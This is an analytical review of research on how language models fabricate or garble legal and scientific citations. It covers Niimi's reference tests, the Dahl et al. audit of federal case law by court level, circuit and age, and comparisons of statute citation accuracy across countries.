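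Researchers who cannot see a model's training text have to count relevant documents in some other collection. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used a public collection to test 32 models on questions about rare knowledge, and warns that its results are only associations. Work by Kandpal and colleagues gives some support for using a substitute collection. When trivia questions were ranked by number of relevant documents, the order was much the same in all five collections they examined, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

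Ordinary question sets contain too many famous subjects to show the effect of rarity clearly. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a question set built from 16 kinds of facts drawn at random from the database Wikidata, so that its subjects vary widely in popularity. The general pattern was well established by 2026, and the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy falls non-linearly as facts become rarer.

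### Niimi's tests of scientific references

Scientific references are the closest parallel to legal citations, because both have a name, a source, a volume, a page and a citation count. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics. The model had to return the author, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages in a fixed format. It could leave a field blank but could not add an explanation, and Niimi thinks this effectively ruled out "I don't know". He checked the 100 references by hand in Google Scholar and collected citation counts there in October 2025.

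Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors in the details, and 17 matched no paper. Niimi split the references at the median of 818 citations and scored them from 0 to 2. The highly cited half averaged 1.25 and the less cited half 0.73. This comparison includes the 17 invented papers, which cannot have citations. If he counted them as having none, they automatically lowered the less cited half's average.

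The main result concerns 81 references to real papers. Niimi used software to measure the similarity between each generated reference and the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between this similarity and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. The fitted line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

It gives 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Citation count accounts for 56% of the variation. Papers that the model invented entirely have no citation count, just as *Varghese* had none, so the correlation leaves them out and shows only how well the model reproduces real papers.

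*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) extends the analysis of the same 100 references and reports two thresholds. The first is the midpoint of a logistic curve, near 90 citations, where Niimi thinks the model starts to shift from composing references to recalling them. The second is 1,248 citations, where near-perfect references begin. His first study put the thresholds at about 100 and 1,000.

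The upper threshold, about 1,200 citations, is the weaker of the two. It is the citation count of a single paper, the least cited in the cluster of near-perfect matches, and the fitted line gives an average similarity of only 0.76 at that count. GPT-4.1 also made errors on some papers with many more citations. It gave the wrong journal, volume, year and pages for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which has 12,218 citations. In this sample, perfect recall becomes possible at the threshold but isn't guaranteed above it.

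For the 68 partly correct references, Niimi also checked each field separately:

| Field | Correlation with log citation count | Nearest part of a legal citation |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Case name |
| Co-authors | 0.57 | None |
| First author | 0.50 | None |
| Journal | 0.37 | Reporter series |
| Pages | 0.31 | Page |
| Volume | 0.25 | Volume |
| Year | 0.04 | Year |

Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as a paper's citations increased. Journal names and co-authors were mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volumes and pages were unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning titles and first authors in many places but printing volumes and pages only in reference lists.

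A reporter citation consists of the parts that GPT-4.1 learned worst. If the pattern holds in law, a model will often give a real case name with the wrong numbers, which is a fabrication under the definition used here even though the case exists. Counting only invented case names would miss these errors.

Results may be somewhat better in law, because lawyers normally print the volume and page right beside the case name, so a model learns the name and numbers together from each citation in an opinion. The field-by-field figures also leave out the fifteen completely correct references, many of them to famous papers, so they understate how reliable the numbers were. Niimi's thresholds shouldn't be carried over to court citations, which accumulate at a different rate. The state supreme court decisions that Chang and Miller followed averaged only 36 citations each.

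The prompt may partly explain the result for years. It called for recent papers and used 2023 as the example year, and all four faulty references that Niimi prints as representative are wrongly dated 2023.

He also found that the model merged similar papers. One generated reference combined two articles on generative adversarial networks, which have the same lead author and nearly identical titles, and added a subtitle found in neither. The paper it most resembled has 19,612 citations. Case names can cause the same confusion, as with the two Florida opinions called *Washington v. State*, and a high citation count does not prevent it if another well-known case has a similar name.

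*GhostCite* (2026), a larger study of generated references, supports the general pattern. The references that recurred most often across repeated runs were to famous papers. The share of references that were invented rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. An invented paper has no true date, so these figures show which years models attach to inventions, but they are consistent with the idea that models do badly on very new material.

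### Do larger models and reasoning close the gap?

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as BLOOM has, to answer questions about rare facts well. Later models have done better than this forecast might suggest, but accuracy still depends heavily on size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. At a fixed size, newer models did no better on these questions than older ones, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning.

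Li gives the example of a hacking contest at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could say that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. In the most obscure tier of questions, the best models answered only about 22–28% correctly. Li sorted questions into tiers mainly by which models could answer them, so the tiers alone cannot show that rarity causes errors.

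His questions about computer scientists are more informative. He asked models for a researcher's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Two researchers with similar citation counts could also get very different results. In Li's experience, models recognised researchers whose work had broad impact more reliably than those whose citations were spread over many minor papers. Models may likewise recognise a case that lawyers discuss at length more reliably than one cited equally often but only in passing.

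Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, helped less than model size. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 points. The benefit was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the rarest tier.

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, found a gap that was even harder to close. They asked five open models about 791,060 facts on Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, testing each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They labelled a fact unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's answers were correct. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown. Within one model family, increasing the size from 12 to 31 billion parameters raised the share of known facts in Arabic from 6.5% to 12.9%. On a subset of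 the facts, raising the largest model's reasoning effort made its reasoning about twenty times longer but added only 4.6 points in Arabic.

### Missing storage or failed recall

A model may give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They gave each model the passage just before a fact and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the missing detail. If it usually succeeded, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions.

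The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Rarity affected recall more than storage. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% of facts from rarely viewed ones, but it directly recalled 85% of the stored popular facts and only 63% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

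Other work suggests that models store more facts than they normally produce. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question and found that reasoning let models reach facts they otherwise missed, with larger gains for weaker models. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling a model to think step by step improved its recall by about one percentage point, and that further training can also improve recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model must answer immediately.

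Aijaz and colleagues instead conclude that most of their unknown facts are missing from the models. For 91–98% of these facts, the correct answer never appeared in any of the eight attempts. But they did not give the models the original passage, and under Calderon and colleagues' test a fact can count as stored even if the model never produces it when asked a plain question. Aijaz and colleagues concede that their evidence cannot fully distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it can never retrieve.

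The two studies also used different facts and models. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia pages that strong models have probably learned well, but the smaller models they tested often failed to store them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, storage failures fell from 85% to 23% as size increased from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Aijaz and colleagues used less widely covered facts and no model above 120 billion parameters. Missing storage is therefore more likely to be the problem for small models and very obscure facts, while failed recall is more likely for large models and moderately obscure facts.

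A model could get a reporter citation wrong because it never stored the citation or because it fails to recall it. If it never stored the citation, no rewording of the question will help. If recall is the problem, the model may cite the case correctly within a legal argument that resembles the case's usual context, but wrongly when asked for the citation alone. The direction of the question may matter too. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the source text gives the facts. Lawyers write the case name before the numbers, so a model may find it harder to name the case at 466 U.S. 668 than to give the citation for *Strickland*. A case's citation count is the same however someone asks the question, so it cannot capture any of these differences.

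In Aijaz and colleagues' data, different models tended to miss the same facts. A list of one model's unknown facts identified another's with 76–99% precision, so a predictor that relies on public records could plausibly use a single measure of obscurity for many models. But page views alone were poor at separating known facts from unknown ones, scoring at most 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state before the model answered scored 0.89–0.95. Page views describe a whole article, while the question may concern one small detail in it. Citation counts should better predict whether a model knows a case's reporter citation, since nearly every citation of the case repeats it, but they are likely to be a poorer guide to whether the model knows what the case held.

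## The federal court audit of court level, circuit, centrality and age

Tests on trivia questions and scientific references can only suggest how models handle court cases. Dahl and colleagues tested models directly on American case law in a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*. Later papers, such as Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), still quote their headline result that general-purpose models hallucinate at least 58% of the time.

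The study tested four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. All four answered without access to outside sources. Newer models have since replaced them, so the error rates are out of date, but the patterns by court level, circuit, prominence and age may have persisted.

### Cases and questions

The researchers drew 5,000 published opinions from each of the three federal court levels. They sampled separately from each year and, below the Supreme Court, from each circuit or state to balance the sample. The Supreme Court opinions date from 1794 to 2015, the appeals court opinions from 1895 to 2019 and the district court opinions from 1932 to 2019. Most cases in a sample like this are obscure, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for the cases lawyers ask about most.

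| Task | Question | Court levels | Sample per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is this a real case? | All three | 5,000 |
| Court | Which court decided it? | All three | 5,000 |
| Citation | What is its reporter citation? | All three | 5,000 |
| Author | Who wrote the majority opinion? | All three | 5,000 |
| Quotation | What is a quotation from it? | All three | 5,000 |
| Authority | What is one case that it cites? | All three | 5,000 |
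| Disposition | Did the court affirm or reverse? | Supreme Court, appeals courts | 5,000 |
| Doctrinal agreement | Do these two cases agree? | Supreme Court | 5,000 pairs |
| Overruling year | When did the Court overrule it? | Supreme Court | 279 |
| Factual background, procedural posture, subsequent history, core legal question, central holding | A short summary of each | All three | 100 |

Most prompts gave the case name and reporter citation, but the Citation task gave only the name. The models answered most questions both with no examples (zero-shot) and after three examples with correct answers (few-shot). This came to more than 800,000 queries. Dahl and colleagues base their main results on the few-shot format. The rates below for the first nine tasks are also few-shot unless marked zero-shot.

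### Two ways of finding an error

For the first nine tasks, databases such as the Caselaw Access Project supply the correct answer. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that differ from it:

rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[response ≠ known answer]

N is the number of questions, and the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention.

No database records the answers to the five summary tasks, such as what a case held. For these, Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, at a setting that lets a model's answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 to check GPT-4's judgments. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, GPT-4's agreement was 0.87 with one researcher and 0.77 with the other, and the researchers' agreement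 with each other was 0.79.

This method misses false answers that a model repeats, so Dahl and colleagues call the result a lower bound. GPT-4 contradicted itself on the subsequent history of only 8% of Supreme Court cases. It tended to state that the litigation ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although the Court often sends cases back to a lower court.

Strictly, the bound applies to pairs of answers. If a model is right 70% of the time, one answer will be right and the other wrong in 42% of pairs, so the contradiction rate can exceed the 30% of answers that are false. The share of individual answers that are false must be at least half the contradiction rate. GPT-4 contradicted itself on the central holding of 60% of Supreme Court cases, so at least about 30% of its answers were false, and the true share may be far higher. Stanford HAI, the university's artificial intelligence institute,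 gives a figure of at least 75% for questions about a court's core ruling, which is higher than several of the rates in the article's table.

### Citations and authorities at each court level

The pooled error rate on the database-checked tasks ranges from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. In the pooled results, every model does best on Supreme Court cases, worse on appeals court cases and worst on district court cases. Dahl and colleagues write that this order holds across all tasks, but their tables contain many exceptions. For example, GPT-4 wrongly denied the existence of 18.1% of the Supreme Court cases and 4.8% of the district court cases. It also named the wrong author for 96.2% of appeals court opinions and 92.1% of district court opinions.

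The Citation task comes closest to measuring fabrication, because a wrong answer pairs a real case name with a volume and page where that case does not appear. The article reports the rates of wrong answers and its online appendix reports the abstentions, so the remainder must be correct answers.

| Model and outcome (few-shot) | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
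| GPT-4: wrong | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4: abstained | 17.5% | 52.7% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4: correct | 13.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5: wrong | 64.1% | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-3.5: abstained | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5: correct | 35.7% | 7.4% | 0.4% |

GPT-4 almost never gave the correct citation for a district court case, but its hallucination rate was lowest for district courts because it usually declined to answer. When it did give a citation, it was wrong 84% of the time for the Supreme Court and about 99% of the time for the lower courts. Dahl and colleagues describe abstentions as generally rare and without much effect on their findings, but on this task abstentions reverse the comparison between the Supreme Court and the district courts.

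Correct answers show a more consistent pattern. Both OpenAI models gave the right citation much less often for lower-court cases than for Supreme Court cases. PaLM 2 was right for 16.7% of Supreme Court cases and 0.1% of cases at each lower level, and Llama 2 fell from 4.7% to roughly zero. These drops are the study's best evidence that models store less information about lower-court citations.

A model that can't produce the correct citation may invent one or abstain, depending partly on the prompt. Adding three examples raised GPT-4's abstention rate on district court citations from 38.6% to 72.9%, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 29.5% to 5.4%. Obscurity may therefore be a better predictor of missing knowledge than of fabrication. To predict fabrication, a researcher would also need to know how likely a given model is to abstain.

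The Citation task may also exaggerate the difference between courts. The prompt gave no year, and many opinions share a name such as *United States v. Smith*. A correct citation for a different case of that name would have been scored as wrong. This probably affected the lower courts more, because they have published far more opinions.

On the Authority task, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer for 82.8% of Supreme Court opinions, 95.8% of appeals court opinions and 92.8% of district court opinions. The other three models had error rates between 91.6% and 99.9%. Some wrong answers may be real cases that the opinion does not cite, so these rates don't measure fabrication alone.

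A correct answer on this task can also be a lucky guess. The researchers accepted any case that the opinion cites for any purpose, and a few cases are cited in many opinions. A model that always answered 477 U.S. 242, the citation for *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, would be right about many district court opinions without using any information about them. This could be why GPT-4 did slightly better on district courts than on appeals courts.

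The Quotation task shows almost nothing about court level. GPT-4's wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100% at all three levels, so it produced virtually no accepted quotation from any opinion. A failure rate this high may mean that the scoring rejected some genuine quotations.

### The number of possible answers

The Court task gave the model a reporter citation, which reveals the court level. That leaves one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals court case and 94 for a district court case. Dahl and colleagues therefore expected the task to be harder for lower courts, but they still included it in the pooled comparison.

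GPT-4 named the wrong court for none of the Supreme Court cases, 49.1% of the appeals court cases and 83.1% of the district court cases. Random guessing would have been wrong 0%, 92% and 99% of the time. Whether GPT-4 performed worse on district courts than on appeals courts depends on how one adjusts for chance. Its accuracy was about sixteen times chance for district courts and about seven times chance for appeals courts. But it closed only 16% of the gap between chance and a perfect score for district courts, compared with 47% for appeals courts.

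The Court task has a large effect on the pooled result. The following figures are simple averages of the few-shot error rates on the six tasks that cover all three court levels, with and without the Court task.

| Model | All six: Supreme Court / appeals / district | Without the Court task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% / 61% / 62% | 67% / 63% / 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% / 75% / 79% | 68% / 78% / 77% |
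| PaLM 2 | 61% / 78% / 80% | 73% / 80% / 80% |
| Llama 2 | 80% / 95% / 98% | 96% / 100% / 100% |

Without the Court task, the difference between appeals and district courts disappears for three models. For GPT-4 the order of all three court levels reverses, mainly because it abstained so often on lower-court citations. If abstentions count as failures, GPT-4's averages without the Court task become 74%, 81% and 78%, and the Supreme Court again has the best result. The advantage of Supreme Court cases therefore seems real, though smaller than the pooled results suggest. The evidence for a further drop from appeals to district courts is weak outside the Citation task.

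Some other tasks have a similar problem. The Author task is easier for Supreme Court cases because fewer than 120 people have ever sat on that court, while the lower courts have had thousands of judges. The Disposition task has two possible answers, and the models were wrong about half the time. Including it lowers the pooled error rates for the Supreme Court and the appeals courts, but Dahl and colleagues did not use it for district courts.

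The ages of the cases, by contrast, may hide part of the Supreme Court's advantage. Because the researchers balanced the sample by year, roughly half of the Supreme Court cases must date from before about 1910, whereas the district court cases start in 1932. If models do badly on very old cases, these cases lower their Supreme Court score.

The summary tasks don't ask the model to choose from a list of courts or judges. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the central holding of 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals court cases and 77% of district court cases. GPT-3.5's rates were 73%, 87% and 73%. With only 100 cases per level, each figure has a standard error of three to five percentage points. The results indicate that GPT-4 does better on Supreme Court cases, but again show no clear drop in performance from appeals courts to district courts.

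### Circuits and states

To compare circuits, Dahl and colleagues pooled all four models and all the tasks checked against a database. They left out cases before 1982, when the youngest circuit began work. The models did best on the Ninth Circuit (California and its neighbours), the Second (New York), the Third (which includes Delaware) and the First (New England). They tended to do worst on circuits in the middle of the country.

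Dahl and colleagues connect this to the circuits' influence. The Second Circuit has shaped financial law, the Third hears disputes involving the many companies registered in Delaware, and the Ninth handles more cases than any other circuit. But the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential federal appeals court. Dahl and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and do not explain it.

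One possible explanation is that the models guessed prominent courts when they didn't know the answer. A model that answers "Ninth Circuit" whenever it is unsure will do well on Ninth Circuit cases without recognising any of them. Dahl and colleagues report that models named the best-known answers too often on the Court and Author tasks. The D.C. Circuit would score badly if models seldom guessed it. Error rates by circuit for the Citation task alone would test this explanation, but the study reports only rates pooled across tasks.

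The D.C. Circuit also hears relatively few cases, so its opinions may make up less of the training text than its reputation suggests. But the First Circuit is small too, and its results were among the best. The study did not compare circuits by how often courts cite their opinions.

The online appendix repeats the comparison with cases from all years. The Ninth and Second Circuits stay at the top, while the Eleventh and Federal Circuits improve. The latter two were created in 1981 and 1982, so all their cases are fairly recent, which Dahl and colleagues think explains the improvement. A ranking of circuits can therefore change with the ages of the cases in it.

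The appendix also maps errors on district court cases by state. New York has a particularly low error rate, and Hawaii and Idaho do surprisingly well. Hawaii and Idaho each have a single federal district, so a model that identifies the state has also identified the court. New York has four districts, but a model may often name one of them by default. The number of districts can't be the whole explanation, because about half the states have only one and Dahl and colleagues single out just Hawaii and Idaho among them.

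### Centrality and age within the Supreme Court

The test of prominence uses only Supreme Court cases, ranked by PageRank percentile from the Caselaw Access Project. Error falls as the percentile rises. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the decline becomes much steeper around the 90th percentile, but Llama 2 shows no such change. Dahl and colleagues suggest that the first three models favour the best-known decisions even within the Supreme Court.

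The bend may come from plotting against percentiles rather than from a real threshold. Percentiles space cases evenly, even though citation counts are heavily skewed. In the Supreme Court network of Fowler and colleagues, citation counts reach only 11 at the 75th percentile but 355 at the top. If error fell smoothly with the logarithm of the citation count, a plot against percentiles would still drop sharply near the right-hand edge. PageRank scores are probably skewed in a similar way. A plot against raw scores or citation counts would show whether there is a real threshold near the 90th percentile.

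*Evaluating LLM-based Approaches to Legal Citation Prediction*, a 2024 Australian case study, offers some evidence from outside the U.S. Supreme Court. It found 100% accuracy for cases with more than 100 citations in its dataset and less than 40% for those with 20 or fewer. Default answers could also contribute to this gap, because a system that often gives common citations will tend to be right when the answer is common.

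Error also varies with the year of decision. Models did best on Supreme Court cases decided while Earl Warren was Chief Justice, from 1953 to 1969, and worst on the oldest and newest cases. The sample ends in 2015, years before these models came out, so the newest cases were probably in the training text, but they had had less time to accumulate citations.

Some tasks may add to the age effect. Early opinions cite few precedents, so the Authority task has fewer correct answers for them. The bound volumes of *United States Reports* come out years after a decision, so lawyers initially cite it to a different reporter, and a model has fewer chances to learn the official page number.

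Dahl and colleagues plot error against one characteristic at a time. They do not compare old and new cases with the same PageRank, and they do not test PageRank in the lower courts. Neither the article nor the online appendix reports a regression that includes court level, centrality and age together. The study therefore cannot show whether court level still predicts error among cases with equal citation counts.

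These characteristics overlap heavily. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) maps a network of copyright fair use cases. Most of the cases, particularly those from district courts, have low PageRank, while a few Supreme Court landmarks have very high scores. Dahl and colleagues have released their queries and the models' responses, so others could try to separate court level from centrality using the original data.

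### Famous justices, false premises and overconfidence

When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models named a small number of justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion. PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, whom lawyers remember more for his dissents, including the one in *Dred Scott*, so fame explains the choice of McLean less well than the choice of Story. A model that names Story by default will be right whenever he did write the opinion, which can make it look knowledgeable about him.

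The appendix also tests whether models accept invented cases, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262". In the zero-shot format, GPT-3.5 accepted 66.1% of fake Supreme Court cases, 79.9% of fake appeals court cases and 96.8% of fake district court cases. PaLM 2's rates were 17.1%, 67.4% and 70.6%, and GPT-4's were 0%, 3.4% and 6.6%. An invented case's citation still implies a court level, and that level helped predict whether each of these three models would accept the case.

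Dahl and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low rates to a tendency to deny that any case exists. That seems too harsh, because GPT-4 accepted about 80% of the real Supreme Court cases in the same format. It may have recognised some of the invented names as unlikely.

Questions with false premises caused more errors. GPT-4 accepted the premise for 69.1% of Supreme Court cases and 84.2% of appeals court cases when asked what a named judge had argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote. It also gave a year of overruling for 53.1% of Supreme Court cases that the Court had never overruled. Schwartz's request for cases in the *Mata* dispute carried a similar risk.

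To measure overconfidence, the researchers sampled ten more answers to a question and used the share that matched the model's main answer as its confidence. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A gap of 0 means perfect calibration. The pooled gap was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Rescaling GPT-4's confidence afterward reduced its gap to 0.033.

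Dahl and colleagues report that calibration is worse for lower courts. The Court task fits this description, as GPT-4's calibration gap is 0 for the Supreme Court, 0.345 for appeals courts and 0.145 for district courts. On the Citation task, however, GPT-4's gap shrinks from 0.191 for the Supreme Court to 0.138 for appeals courts and 0.099 for district courts. Its gap on the Author task also shrinks at each lower court level, and PaLM 2's gaps shrink on both tasks.

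A model can have a small gap without knowing the law. PaLM 2's gap for district court citations was only 0.001, since it was almost always wrong and its repeated answers almost never agreed. The small gap is still useful, because a user who asked the same question several times would have seen that the model was guessing.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparisons by circuit, centrality and age on models from 2025 or 2026. Later studies test parts of the question with different tasks, so comparing their rates with the audit's does not measure how much models have improved since 2023.

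The nearest successor to the Authority task is the citation retrieval test in *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026). It describes a legal problem and asks for the authorities that a court cited in deciding it. The best of 21 models scored 6.8 out of 100. Finding these authorities is harder than naming any one citation from a given opinion, so the low score doesn't mean newer models know less than GPT-4 did. Without web search, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 52.8% on the legal questions in *HalluHard* (2026), and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 had a rate of 33.5%.

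*Place Matters* (2025) followed up on jurisdiction more directly, finding that hallucination rates varied with the place a legal question concerned. It did not try to establish the cause.

Demir counts wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions separately, which avoids the ambiguity about abstention in the 2023 results. He gave language models a passage that cites a case and asked them to choose the case's holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, the list did not include the correct holding. Six models still picked one of the listed holdings in 38% to 86% of those items, even though "none of these" was an option. Because the test supplies the passage and the options, it measures willingness to guess more than memory of the case. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model he tested, guessed most often.

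## Comparisons between countries, states and legal systems

The audit by Dahl and colleagues found differences between federal circuits that were hard to interpret, partly because models may name famous courts by default. Other researchers have compared cities, countries and American states, mostly with questions about statutes rather than cases. Error rates vary widely between places, but the places also differ in language, legal tradition, how often their law changes and how much people write about it online. Most comparisons mix several of these differences.

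### One set of problems in three cities

For *Place Matters*, researchers rewrote 100 questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit to remove anything that revealed where the problem arose. The questions were split equally among housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. The researchers then told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it.

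The researchers asked each question ten times and kept the most common response. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. A slightly wrong subsection counted as a minor error, and a summary that did not match the provision counted as a major one. The lawyers' agreement on responses they both marked was 0.66, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

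| Place | Any error | Major error | Different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 37 |
| London | 55% | 37% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 62 |

The researchers did not count replies that no written law applied as errors. Gemini gave 75 of these 86 replies. Excluding all 86 raises the cities' error rates to 50%, 61% and 68%. The order of the cities stays the same, but Gemini drops from second place to clearly last.

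Los Angeles may have been easier partly because California puts much of its law into a few large codes. A model that cites the California Family Code for every family question usually has the right law, whereas family law in London is spread over several acts. Only 0.5% of responses in the whole study cited a law that did not exist, and nearly all the errors were wrong provisions or wrong summaries.

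The results for Sydney differ greatly between state and federal law. The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act, a New South Wales statute, 32 times and made an error every time. They cited the federal Fair Work Act 33 times and made errors in 39% of those responses. The researchers suggest that models see more text about laws that cover a whole country.

Housing questions may also be harder, since the models did worse on them than on employment questions in all three cities. The gap was 12 percentage points in Los Angeles and 13 in London, but 37 in Sydney. The topic therefore leaves roughly 25 points of Sydney's gap unexplained, although each rate rests on only 25 scenarios. In Los Angeles and London, housing and employment law come mostly from the same legislature, while in Sydney housing law is state law and employment law is federal. On employment questions alone, Sydney's error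 rate was 41%, slightly below the 43% for Los Angeles.

### Why numbered codes change the kind of error

In Colombia the main sources of law are codes and statutes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without search on 1,042 questions. For 350 questions with written answers, they classified every citation of a numbered norm (a legal rule, such as an article of a code). Of these 5,140 citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a norm that does not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 49B. Invented norms were most common in weak models, reaching 5.8% of citations for Amazon's Nova Lite.

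GPT-5.4 did the classifying, so it also graded its own answers, and a model that misremembers an article could repeat the mistake when grading. A legal expert and two students therefore checked a sample by hand. They agreed with GPT-5.4 on 91% of the answers that cited a norm. All the disagreements were bad citations that GPT-5.4 had missed, so the true share of bad citations is probably somewhat above 47%.

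Language models are unlikely to invent an article of a numbered code, because the articles run in sequence. China's Civil Code has 1,260 articles, so any number from 1 to 1,260 refers to a real one. Models are more likely to invent a reporter citation, because the case name, volume and page must all belong together, and most combinations match no case.

The difference also depends on how one classifies errors. A model that gets a number wrong is counted as fabricating authority if the number is a case's page, but as citing a real authority for the wrong point if it is an article of a code. A low fabrication rate in a code-based system is therefore poor evidence that models cite its law accurately. Software that checked only whether a norm exists would have passed 98% of the Colombian citations, even though barely half were right.

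Comparing several models would not have solved the problem either. When models answered multiple-choice questions wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84%, lower than the best single model, which scored 91%.

### Statutes and precedents in the same answers

Lawyers in code-based systems cite precedents as well as statutes, so researchers can compare how accurately models cite each within one country. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus write 189 answers to bar exam questions. A law school graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 statute mentions and 66.9% of the 441 precedent mentions were false.

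The country, language, questions and models are the same for both figures, but the method favoured statutes in two ways. First, the prompt included the relevant articles for a third of the answers. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if every false statute mention came from the other answers, the false rate among their statute mentions would be at most about 25%. Second, the graduate accepted a bare article number if the article existed, so the check missed real articles cited for the wrong point, the most common citation error in Colombia. The results also depend heavily on o3, which made 60% of all the mentions and 80% of the false ones.

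*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) treats invented precedents as a greater danger in common law systems, where judges rely more on precedent. That is a reasonable point about consequences, but the Japanese results suggest that models also readily invent precedents in a code-based system. The type of source may therefore predict fabrication better than the country's legal tradition does.

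Questions about statutes can also be hard for models. In the Colombian test, four of the ten hardest written questions asked for an exact article of a 2022 statute on conciliation, and three asked which judge wrote a particular ruling.

### Language and legal tradition

An Arabic-speaking user might get worse answers because models handle Arabic badly or because they know little about the law in question. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) separated these explanations by asking three freely available models, in both Arabic and English, about the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and its Saudi counterpart. When asked which article governs a topic, the models were right 94–100% of the time for the GDPR and 7–40% of the time for the Saudi law. Accuracy differed little between the two languages and was not consistently higher in English.

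The number of possible answers can't explain the gap, because the GDPR has 99 articles and the Saudi law only 43. Usage limits cut the data to 372 of 720 planned responses, but the order of questions was random and the gap is very large. The language of the training text could still matter, since much of the writing about the Saudi law is presumably in Arabic. The Saudi law is also newer, and the government has already amended it.

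Alrajeh calls a wrong article number a fabrication, though nearly all the numbers the models gave probably belong to real articles. On questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations to the Saudi law were within three articles of the right one. Random wrong guesses would be that close only about 15% of the time, so the models seem to have learned roughly where the right article was. They also defaulted to certain articles, wrongly citing Article 13 twelve times. None of the 15 responses about rights that exist only in the GDPR gave the GDPR's article number for the Saudi law.

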